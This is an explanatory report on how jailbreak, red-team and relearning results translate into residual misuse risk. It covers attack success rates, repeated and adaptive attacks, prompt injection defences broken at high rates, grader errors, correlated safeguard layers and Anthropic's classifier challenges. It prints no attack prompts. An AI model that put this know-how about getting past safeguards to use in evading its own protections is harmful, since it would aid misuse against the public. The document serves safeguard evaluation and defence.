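# Metrics that turn jailbreak and relearning results into residual misuse risk

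## From a broken safeguard to a level of risk

Misuse safeguards are technical measures that AI developers use to try to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of their models. Developers and governments worry most about large-scale harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's advice or a cyberattack that a model carries out on request. To test a safeguard, a developer or an outside body has a red team, a group of people who try to break the safeguard and report what they managed to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs many of these tests.

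Red teams report how much time or money it takes to break a model's safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies said that breaking some models took ten minutes and, six months later, seven hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four models cost under $300 each to break. But an official who has to judge whether such a model should be on the market wants to know how much more likely it makes a mass-casualty attack. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break could provide a great deal of protection or almost none, depending on who is breaking it and how far the model's answers then bring them towards a working weapon.

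People who work on these tests acknowledge the gap between test results and risk. In Google DeepMind's safety strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that red-teaming can quantify how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this number to overall risk needs more research. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the questions of which metrics to use and what threshold on each would correspond to a given level of risk. For biology, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

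### Access gates and knowledge removal

Some safeguards, called access gates, leave the dangerous capability in the model and block its use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that read the request or the draft answer and block it if it is harmful. Account bans shut out users who keep trying. Other safeguards, called knowledge removal, keep or take the hazardous knowledge out of the model. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns the material, or try to erase it afterwards with further training, which is called unlearning.

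*Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, makes much the same distinction. It classes filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation" and divides the access gates into behavioural training, monitoring and control over who may use the model. In mid-2025, every member firm's safety framework mentioned refusal training and the monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some mentioned filtering or unlearning.

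The two kinds of safeguard face different attackers. Anyone with an account can attack an access gate through a chat window or a programming interface (API) by using a jailbreak, an input strategy that gets a safeguarded model to give help it should refuse. A person who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has an easier job. Classifiers and account bans run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. Refusal training is, but a short round of further training (fine-tuning) easily removes it, as Shah and colleagues note. Outsiders can get the weights when a developer publishes them, as with open-weight models, or when somebody steals them. Customers of a fine-tuning API have an intermediate level of access, since they can train the model further without holding its weights.

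If knowledge has been removed from a model, a user who gets past its refusals should be able to extract little of it. But removal is often incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum warns that particular ways of prompting sometimes recover unlearned material, and that a model may work out the missing parts from related knowledge it still has. An attacker who can train the model is a more serious threat, because they can put the knowledge back, which is called relearning. Shah and colleagues set the demanding standard that restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. They say it is contested whether any published unlearning method truly removes knowledge, but they think that even a partial increase in the resources needed to restore it is worth having for a model whose weights stay private. Filtering has a somewhat better record but the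 same weakness. In October 2026 AISI found it effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### Two arguments for releasing a model

To justify a release, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Shah and colleagues take this definition from a British defence standard and describe two forms of safety case that apply to misuse.

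In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot give the help in question. The evidence comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which are sets of proxy tasks. Testers have to use proxies because they cannot ethically check whether an amateur with the model builds a bioweapon. They can instead check, for example, whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the process. If the model does badly on such tasks, the developer concludes that it needs no special safeguards.

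The weak point is the effort that went into the test. A model may fail because the testers prompted it poorly. Shah and colleagues see no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough, and they cite other researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with methods such as giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step.

In a safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the model can help with misuse but claims that attackers cannot get that help. Google DeepMind calls this a "red teamed" case in the summary of its account and a "control" case in the main text. The evidence is that a red team failed to get the help, or succeeded only with a lot of time and resources. Shah and colleagues say it is naive to conclude that outsiders cannot misuse the model because the developer's own staff could not, since outsiders may put in far more effort.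 They propose giving the red team advantages that an attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or deliberately loosened ones. It is still a matter of judgement how large an advantage is needed to make up for a given difference in effort.

Developers can seldom choose freely between the two arguments. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), developers at that time relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they stated them explicitly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can no longer make that argument once capability tests show that a model can give an attacker meaningful help. The developer then has to show that safeguards reduce the actual risk to that of a weaker model without safeguards. The paper appeared shortly after Anthropic activated a stricter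 tier of protection for its latest model and OpenAI described its own models as close to its "high" risk threshold.

Knowledge removal fits partly under each of the two arguments. Google DeepMind's account lists it among the mitigations for a model with dangerous capabilities, but if removal works, the model cannot help with misuse. That remains true only until someone restores the knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to show that the model is incapable both as published and after an attacker has trained it.

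### Uplift, residual risk and the need for two tests

Both arguments depend on how much the model adds to an attacker's own means. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as a marginal increase in a user's ability. For a risk estimate, it is more useful to define uplift narrowly, as the increase in an attacker's chance of success from having the AI system. To take invented figures, if a lone attacker with textbooks and a search engine succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and three times in 1,000 with the model as well, the uplift is two in 1,000. A model that answers every question correctly gives no uplift if the attacker would have found the same information anyway.

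Residual misuse risk is the expected harm that a model adds through misuse despite its safeguards. "Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability, so a small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a near-certain nuisance. The risk depends on uplift, how many people attempt misuse, and how much damage each success does. Clymer and colleagues define their safety claim in terms of expected harm. They claim that, with safeguards in place, expected large-scale harm stays below a stated threshold, such as a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. They subtract the risk that would exist if nobody had deployed the model.

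Estimating this quantity takes more than one test. Testing a version of the model that has no safeguards and refuses nothing approximates the worst case, in which an attacker can use all of the model's capabilities. A test with safeguards in place estimates how much of that capability a real user can reach. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) works through the possible combinations of results.

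| Test without safeguards | Test with safeguards | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Model refuses reliably | Likely safe through an API and as open weights |
| No dangerous capability | Model often complies | Possibly safe now; stronger safeguards needed before a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability | Model refuses reliably | Possibly safe through a restricted API; no access to the weights |
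| Dangerous capability | Model often complies | No deployment in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

A tester who knows only that a model complies with harmful requests cannot tell whether its answers would help an attacker. If the model only refuses, the tester does not know what harmful capabilities a new jailbreak or theft of the weights would make available. Bowen and colleagues add that a test with safeguards gives only a lower bound on the harm, because no red team finds every exploit. A test without safeguards can also underestimate the harm, because testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do.

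In a late 2026 test reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, at median costs of $168 and $429 respectively. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. The result makes it much harder to argue that these models are safe because they cannot carry out cyberattacks. It does not show what an ordinary customer could get out of them, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

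Developers have not always run both tests, or run them properly. Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that few covered both versions of a model; OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the fullest exception. Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests. A grader who counts such refusals as failures will mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability. Data filtering cannot be switched off in a trained model, so the comparison requires a second model whose training data still contain the hazardous material.

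### The steps from one answer to expected harm

To get from a red team's first success to an estimate of residual risk, evaluators have to estimate several quantities in between, each of which requires information that the previous one does not contain.

1. Success on a request. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a response that graders judge harmful.
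2. Breadth and quality of the answers. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a harmful domain, while a question-specific one needs reworking for the next question. Quality matters too, because some jailbreaks leave the model less competent than it was. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer of the model without safeguards.
3. Effort to obtain them. For an access gate this is time, attempts or money; for removed knowledge it is the data and computation that relearning takes.
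4. Help across a whole project. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it. Over such a period the attacker needs many correct answers, has to notice the wrong ones, and must keep access to the model.
5. Change in the attacker's chance of success, which is uplift.
6. Expected harm, which brings in the number of people who try and the damage that a success would do.

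A figure early in the list can be high even when the harm at the end is small. An attack that succeeds on every request adds almost no risk if the answers are wrong, or if the attacker's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill. Conversely, a safeguard that stops 95 attempts in 100 may offer only slight protection against someone who can keep trying all week.

Extreme results need little further analysis. If breaking the safeguards plainly takes more time than the model's help would save, threat experts can say so without a calculation, as Clymer and colleagues observe. For results in the middle range, they propose a quantitative "uplift model", whose inputs include surveyed expert judgement as well as measurements. The later quantities are therefore less certain than the earlier ones, and a precise number of red-team hours does not make the final estimate precise.

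### Five steps, and a named attacker

AISI's 2025 *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes an orderly procedure for gathering this evidence. A shorter version appears in the post *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

First, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve. For example, if a usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out, and the developer preferably specifies the attackers and assumptions it has in mind. Second, the developer lists the planned safeguards, including those that keep users from the system's harmful behaviour, those that keep threat actors from using the system at all, and those that maintain the other two over time. Third, it documents evidence that the safeguards suffice, from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks, and has third parties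 gather or assess some of it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Last, it decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements, and ideally shows its reasoning to outsiders.

The procedure contains no formula and sets no pass mark. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, built their safety case on it to supply the missing calculation. The procedure also leaves out security against model theft, so a developer can follow all five steps without addressing an attacker who steals the weights.

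Naming the attacker is the part of the first step that most affects the later ones, because a safeguard's strength depends on the attacker's skill, money and time. Work that took AISI's specialists seven hours might take a beginner weeks. A well-funded group could hire its own specialists, and a state that steals the weights avoids the classifiers altogether. Clymer and colleagues define their attacker as a novice, meaning one person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The red team therefore has to be more competent on average than such novices, with competitive resources and a good incentive to succeed. Otherwise, its failures don't show that novices would fail too. The first step also has to specify the deployment. GovAI recommends a separate judgement for each major configuration, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards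 to different customers.

Assuming that the attacker is a novice also limits what the finished argument covers. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues needs a separate claim that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm. Red-teaming to test what a novice could do does not support that claim. If the model would also help a trained virologist, or a group with a million dollars, the developer needs other evidence about the risk from those users.

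## Attack success rate and what an adaptive attacker does to it

Suppose a red team uses a jailbreak to send a model 200 harmful requests, and graders judge 30 of the answers harmful. The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. Researchers routinely use such rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. The rate depends on the testers' choices, so it is not simply the chance that an attacker gets what they want. Testers choose which requests to send, which attack to use, how many tries to allow on each request, who or what grades the answers, and how harmful an answer has to be to count.

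The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate is the share of requests broken, not of attacks that succeeded. A tester can make a hundred attempts at one request and count it as broken if a single attempt succeeds.

Some of the requests may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that they took to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. They reported that a jailbreak succeeded over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

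The attack success rate also depends on the scores an answer needs to count as a success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI has three automated graders score every answer from 0 to 1. An answer counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the share of expected harmful content that it contains. Raising any threshold can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. Two teams that test the same model with the same requests and jailbreak can therefore report different rates if their thresholds differ.

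### Repeated tries

If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 2% and K = 100, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A safeguard that a developer could call 98% effective would therefore fail on most requests if an attacker had an afternoon to keep trying.

Researchers sometimes compare a single-try rate with a many-try rate as if they measured the same thing. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the 89% came from picking the best of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% came from a single answer. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

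They also tested repetition without a jailbreak, sending each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the evaluation by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two teams used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the jailbreak added little to repeating the plain request.

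The formula fails when the tries are not independent or the odds differ between requests. If two of 100 requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average is again 2%, but an attacker who tries each request 100 times still breaks only two. For a given average, uneven odds always lower the many-try rate, so 87% is a ceiling as long as the tries on each request are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in a real model. Changing how the model sampled its answers left the single-try rate near 20% in most settings, but it moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the rate for 49 tries rose.

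Account bans lower an attacker's chance of success because a failed try can prevent later ones. If each failed try carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban (an invented figure), an attacker with one account and a 2% chance per try succeeds before being banned only about 29% of the time. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the next attempt has better odds on the hundredth try than on the first, so the 87% chance of success calculated for 100 independent tries at 2% each may be too low.

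### Variants of the same attack

Most jailbreaks have settings that the attacker can change, and researchers often publish only the result of the best setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further measures:

- Variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate
- Union coverage = requests broken by at least one variant / all requests tested

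In an example with ten requests and three variants, variant A breaks requests 1 to 6, variant B breaks 5 to 8, and variant C breaks 1 and 9. The best rate is 60% and the mean is 40%, so variant sensitivity is (60 − 40) / 60, or 0.33. Together the variants break requests 1 to 9, so union coverage is 90%. A developer who saw only the 60% would overestimate the success rate of a randomly chosen variant and underestimate how many requests an attacker could break by trying all three.

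The gaps in real tests can be large. Against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the best of nine variants of one attack broke 69% of 100 requests and the mean was 39.7%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.425. Union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one variant, was 88%. For a second attack with 36 variants, the best variant broke 81%, the mean was about 16%, and union coverage was 100%. Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer against the second attack judging by the best variant alone, which broke 17%, but union coverage was 43%.

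Both measures depend on which variants the tester includes. Adding useless variants lowers the mean and raises variant sensitivity without changing the threat. Union coverage never falls as variants are added, and some of any increase may come from repeated tries, since a union over 36 variants gives the attacker 36 tries. A fairer comparison would run the best variant 36 times. Maple and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, so the size of these gaps in frontier systems is unknown.

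### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it, which is called static testing. An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular safeguard. They can use everything on the list and anything else they can think of, so on the same requests and with the same grader, they succeed at least as often. The static success rate is therefore a lower bound on the adaptive attacker's rate. It can be much lower than that rate, because developers may have trained or tuned the safeguard on attacks much like those on the list.

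The most thorough comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It covers 12 published defences, and the original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Many of these defences target prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its own user. Two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks are more relevant to misuse, and adaptive attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time against one and 100% against the other.

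In the prompt-injection results, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than static ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a training-based defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against two defences that add protective wording to the prompt, it rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. PIGuard, a classifier, did somewhat better, with an adaptive rate of 71%. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time, so a test that uses only automated attacks may still be too easy.

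These numbers aren't forecasts for a commercial model. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. They also tested each defence with a different procedure, so their success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences. They still think classifiers are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

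In tests from 2026, attack success also rose when the attacker adapted, but by very different amounts. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that kept a fixed jailbreak's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), success rose from 15.9% to 80.6% against the defence SnapGuard, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against DeAction. No standard multiplier can convert a static rate into an adaptive one, and a low static rate can understate the adaptive rate by more than a high one can.

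Some comparisons also exaggerate the gap between static and adaptive attack success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attack success rates against some defences were low in static tests but rose to as much as 50.0% under adaptive attack. The static tests covered 420 cases. Running every adaptive attack on all of them would have taken too many resources, so the researchers used a subset of 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. Part of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases.

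Like any red-team result, an adaptive attack's success rate is only a lower bound. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran two adaptive attacks against the same classifier. The first typically tried 720 candidate prompts per request and got past the classifier on 3% of attempts. The second tried 24 and got past it on 19%. Running only the first attack would have understated the success rate by a factor of about six, and a larger budget for that attack might not have corrected the error.

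FAR.AI's leaderboard of commercial models excludes adaptive attacks, mainly because running them against every request would cost too much. Timm and colleagues therefore present it as a minimum standard and say that meeting it doesn't guarantee that a model is secure.

### Errors by the grader

Automated graders sometimes count an answer as a success when it gives no real help with the harmful request (a false positive) or miss a real success (a false negative). To measure both errors, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand and compared their labels with the automated labels. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and mostly agreed.

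The people and the graders disagreed on 84 answers. Reviewers relabelled these without seeing either verdict and sided with the graders on 18. After this review, the graders' false-positive rate was 2.3% (8 of the 354 answers that were not real successes) and their false-negative rate was 23.6% (58 of the 246 real successes). They missed a third of the real successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

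If the error rates are the same for all answers, the expected reported rate follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give:

reported rate = (1 − false-negative rate) × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With FAR.AI's figures this becomes 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate).

| True success rate | Expected reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% |
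| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 69% |

The reported attack success rate is too low for a weak safeguard and too high for a very strong one, because nearly every success the grader counts against the very strong one is a false alarm. The two errors cancel out when the true rate is about 9%.

False positives add up when a tester repeats an attack. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, the grader wrongly counts 2.3% of its answers as successful attacks, and these mistakes are independent. After 100 tries per request, the grader will have counted at least one success for about 90% of the requests. A tester who counts the best of many tries therefore has to check the apparent successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.

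FAR.AI's error rates also depend on how it chose the 600 answers. It took 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, balanced so that the automated graders had accepted about half of them. Human reviewers found 58 real successes among the roughly 200 rejected answers, or 28%. If the graders accepted only 10% of answers in an ordinary run on these models, and 28% of the rejected answers were still real successes, the true rate would be about 35%. The other 200 answers were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in which the reviewers found no real successes and two false alarms. A correction calculated from one model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

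Grader error can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two models have a true attack success rate of 50% and the grader classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the grader's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the automated grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, most of them from the attack that succeeded most often. Counting these as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. Even a grader that works perfectly may not measure what matters most to an attacker, which is whether the answer is correct. FAR.AI's graders check whether an answer is specific and relevant, but don't directly check its correctness.

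### Zero successes

When a red team tries n times and never succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 independent failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate per try is below about 1%.

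An attack success rate of 1% is still a serious weakness against a persistent attacker, who would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. Finding no successful attacks in n tries therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can also make n tries.

The rule of three assumes independent tries drawn at random from the attacks the tester wants to make a claim about. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations of known jailbreak techniques at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and found none that worked across a whole harmful domain on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule, at most about 0.3% of the pool works on either model, so some 300,000 combinations could still work. This bound holds only if the tests would have recognised a working combination, and the graders are known to miss some successes. FAR.AI uses the same rule to set a lower limit on its estimate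 of the dollar cost of a break.

An expert also put together 500 combinations by hand, and none of them worked on these two models either. That is useful evidence, since on the weaker models the expert found far more working jailbreaks than random search did. But the rule of three doesn't apply to the expert's combinations, because they are not a random sample. The bound from the random sample also doesn't cover a technique that nobody put in the pool.

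### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. If each of two layers lets through 10% of attacks, it is natural to multiply and conclude that 1% get past both. This is correct only if the layers fail independently. For two layers that see the same input, with pass rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their failures, the share that gets past both is

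p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If attacks succeed against each of two layers 10% of the time and the layers' failures have a correlation of 0.5, attacks get past both layers 5.5% of the time, more than five times the 1% given by multiplying the two rates. With a correlation of 1, the second layer adds no protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the assumption that safeguards fail independently, using seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak refusal training. They ran an adaptive attack on 100 harmful requests, three times for each safeguard. The guard classifier was the strongest safeguard, and the other six each let through between 65% and 75% of requests when attacked alone. If those six failed independently, the same attack on all of them together would succeed on about 14% of requests, the product of their individual rates. It succeeded on 57%.

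They also made a more careful prediction without multiplication, by counting the requests on which all six layers had failed when tested separately. This overlap was 47%, still ten points too low. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, since some layers change what the model generates and what later layers receive. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because the attack does not break exactly the same requests each time, even with no safeguard present, and a request drops out of the overlap if a single run misses it.

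The layers could fail together without sharing a design flaw, because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and an easy request tends to get past every layer. Accounting for request difficulty removed 71% of the association between the layers' failures. No pair of safeguards failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same attack gave the same result on an unprotected model.

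With the guard included, the seven-layer system let through only 2% of attacks, but it also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests. The seven layers as a set did not fail independently, but the researchers could not measure how far the guard shared its failures with the others. It blocked 96% of the attack prompts, which left too few failures to compare, and if a layer never fails, its correlation with the others is undefined. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, the full system stopped all 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no success found within their search budget and do not claim that the rate is zero. They say that how to measure shared failures when the safeguards are strong is an open problem.

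A safety case's assumption that safeguards fail independently is hardest to check when the safeguards are strong. It also matters most then, because developers of frontier models rely on strong safeguards. If two layers each let through 1% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 0.01%, but a correlation of only 0.1 between their failures raises that to about 0.11%. To show with 95% confidence that the pair lets through no more than 0.01%, a red team would have to make about 30,000 independent tries against the complete system without a single success, using attacks like those a real attacker would choose.

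## How broad a jailbreak is and how much capability it recovers

Suppose two jailbreaks each get a model to answer the same forbidden question, so both have an attack success rate of 100% on that question. An attacker can reuse the first prompt for the next question but has to rebuild the second each time. The two jailbreaks are equally useful to someone who needs a single answer, but the first is far more dangerous when a long project requires many answers.

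If finding the first working prompt takes F hours and adapting it to each further question takes r hours, then n answers take F + (n − 1) × r hours. In an invented example, F is 10 hours and n is 40. If the prompt works unchanged on every question, r is close to zero and all 40 answers take little more than 10 hours. If adapting it takes three hours per further question, the total is 127 hours. A test with only one question would give 10 hours for both jailbreaks.

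Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It concedes that such a person might instead get a usable plan in one short session and then work without the model. A jailbreak's breadth matters much less for that attacker, and Anthropic says its protection is lower where a small amount of help is enough.

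### Where testers draw the line

A universal jailbreak works across many questions, but developers and testers disagree about how many it must work on to count as universal. Anthropic worries most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a domain. It treats breadth and quality as matters of degree, and its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, pays more for jailbreaks that are broader or preserve more of the model's ability.

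Earlier the same year, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had set a stricter standard, requiring a jailbreak to work on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain. The paper based this requirement on what a non-expert would need from the model: help with nearly every step, specific detail instead of general knowledge, and reliable answers, because a non-expert cannot check them.

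For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one of five domains. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They screen jailbreaks in two smaller rounds, then run each one that passes, unchanged, on all 72 requests in every domain.

Clymer and colleagues give the strictest definition of a universal jailbreak: a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns a question into an input the model responds to as it would with unrestricted access. On this definition, r is practically zero and the answers lose no quality. In their safety case, they plot the number of requests answered against the time spent, so the case does not depend on a cut-off. The curve also includes slow progress by someone who has to rework the jailbreak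 for every question.

A fixed threshold makes models easier to compare, but it can mislead someone assessing the risk from a particular weapon. FAR.AI's rule allows 18 failures in a domain. In biology, half of the 72 requests are technical, spread evenly over six subjects, so a jailbreak could fail on all six technical requests about viruses and still count as universal. A jailbreak that worked only on viruses would not count, although it might be all that one attacker needed.

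The total also depends on counting a jailbreak as universal if it is universal in at least one domain. In July 2026 an expert's 500 combinations of known techniques included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 385 was universal in biology, although the expert's combinations had produced ten that were on the earlier Grok 4.3. The total would therefore mislead an official concerned only with biological weapons.

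That zero is still weak evidence that Grok 4.5 is safe in biology, because FAR.AI's graders miss about a third of real successes there. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, short of the 54 needed to pass. A high threshold and a grader that misses successes can therefore hide a jailbreak that works on nearly every request. However, the error rate comes from a small sample, and the graders evidently don't always miss that many, since the ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did pass.

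### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic ran a public challenge on an early version of its classifiers, which it had trained to block dangerous questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get answers to eight such questions, and an automated scorer gave them feedback. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four (about 1%) got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with a mean of 50 hours.

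A test that stopped after the first question would have recorded 339 successes. Even the people who got to the end could not simply reuse a prompt from one question to the next. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback, and after answering seven, they still needed at least three hours of active work on the last one.

Whether these four people broke the system depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. Anthropic says they found universal jailbreaks. The definition from Clymer and colleagues excludes these jailbreaks, because reworking a question for hours is not a trivial procedure, and the answers usually lacked detail that the model gives without safeguards. FAR.AI's rule would also exclude them, unless a single unchanged prompt had worked on three-quarters of the questions.

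The 1% does not measure a determined attacker's chance of success. Some of the other 335 people may have lost interest after the first question, and someone planning an attack might persist longer. But a real attacker has no scorer to identify which answers are good enough.

### The earlier study with invited testers

Sharma and colleagues had already tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 actively took part. The testers spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of answers from a model without safeguards.

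None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required answers about as detailed as the unsafeguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak. If a jailbreak only had to answer a majority of the questions in half as much detail, at least nine reports would have qualified, and the system would have been judged broken.

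Some of these passes should be discounted because, in the highest-scoring reports, testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers. Some got answers to a milder version of the question, and others got very long answers that scored points through volume. The researchers believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report at first seemed to succeed on every question, but this was because of an error in how the company had deployed the classifiers, which let some text through after they had flagged it. An attacker could benefit from such an error just as they could from a weakness in the classifiers themselves.

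The choice of questions also made a large difference to the results. Testers answered the hardest question in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A developer could make the same classifiers look stronger or weaker by changing the mix of questions, so Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Neither exercise tested the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed. The prototype in the study with invited testers refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The production classifiers are smaller than those in the public challenge, and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic therefore warns that the deployed system may be less robust than the results imply. It adds that attackers' questions may be easier to get answered than the test questions, and that attackers will adapt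 as classifiers become common.

Anthropic also has contrary evidence. It replayed attacks from the earlier red-teaming that had obtained at least half the detail of an unsafeguarded answer. The system it was preparing for release blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system. But this was a static test, meaning nobody had adapted the attacks to the new classifiers.

### Scoring answers against an unsafeguarded model

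In both exercises, the score depended on a rubric, a list of details that a good answer to a particular question should contain. Sharma and colleagues wrote the rubrics by listing the details that commonly appeared in answers from a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer everything. An automated grader checked how many of these details a jailbroken answer contained, and the researchers compared the answer's score with the helpful-only model's average. For example, if that average is 8 points out of 12 and a jailbroken answer gets 6, the jailbreak has recovered 75% of the helpful-only model's performance on that question.

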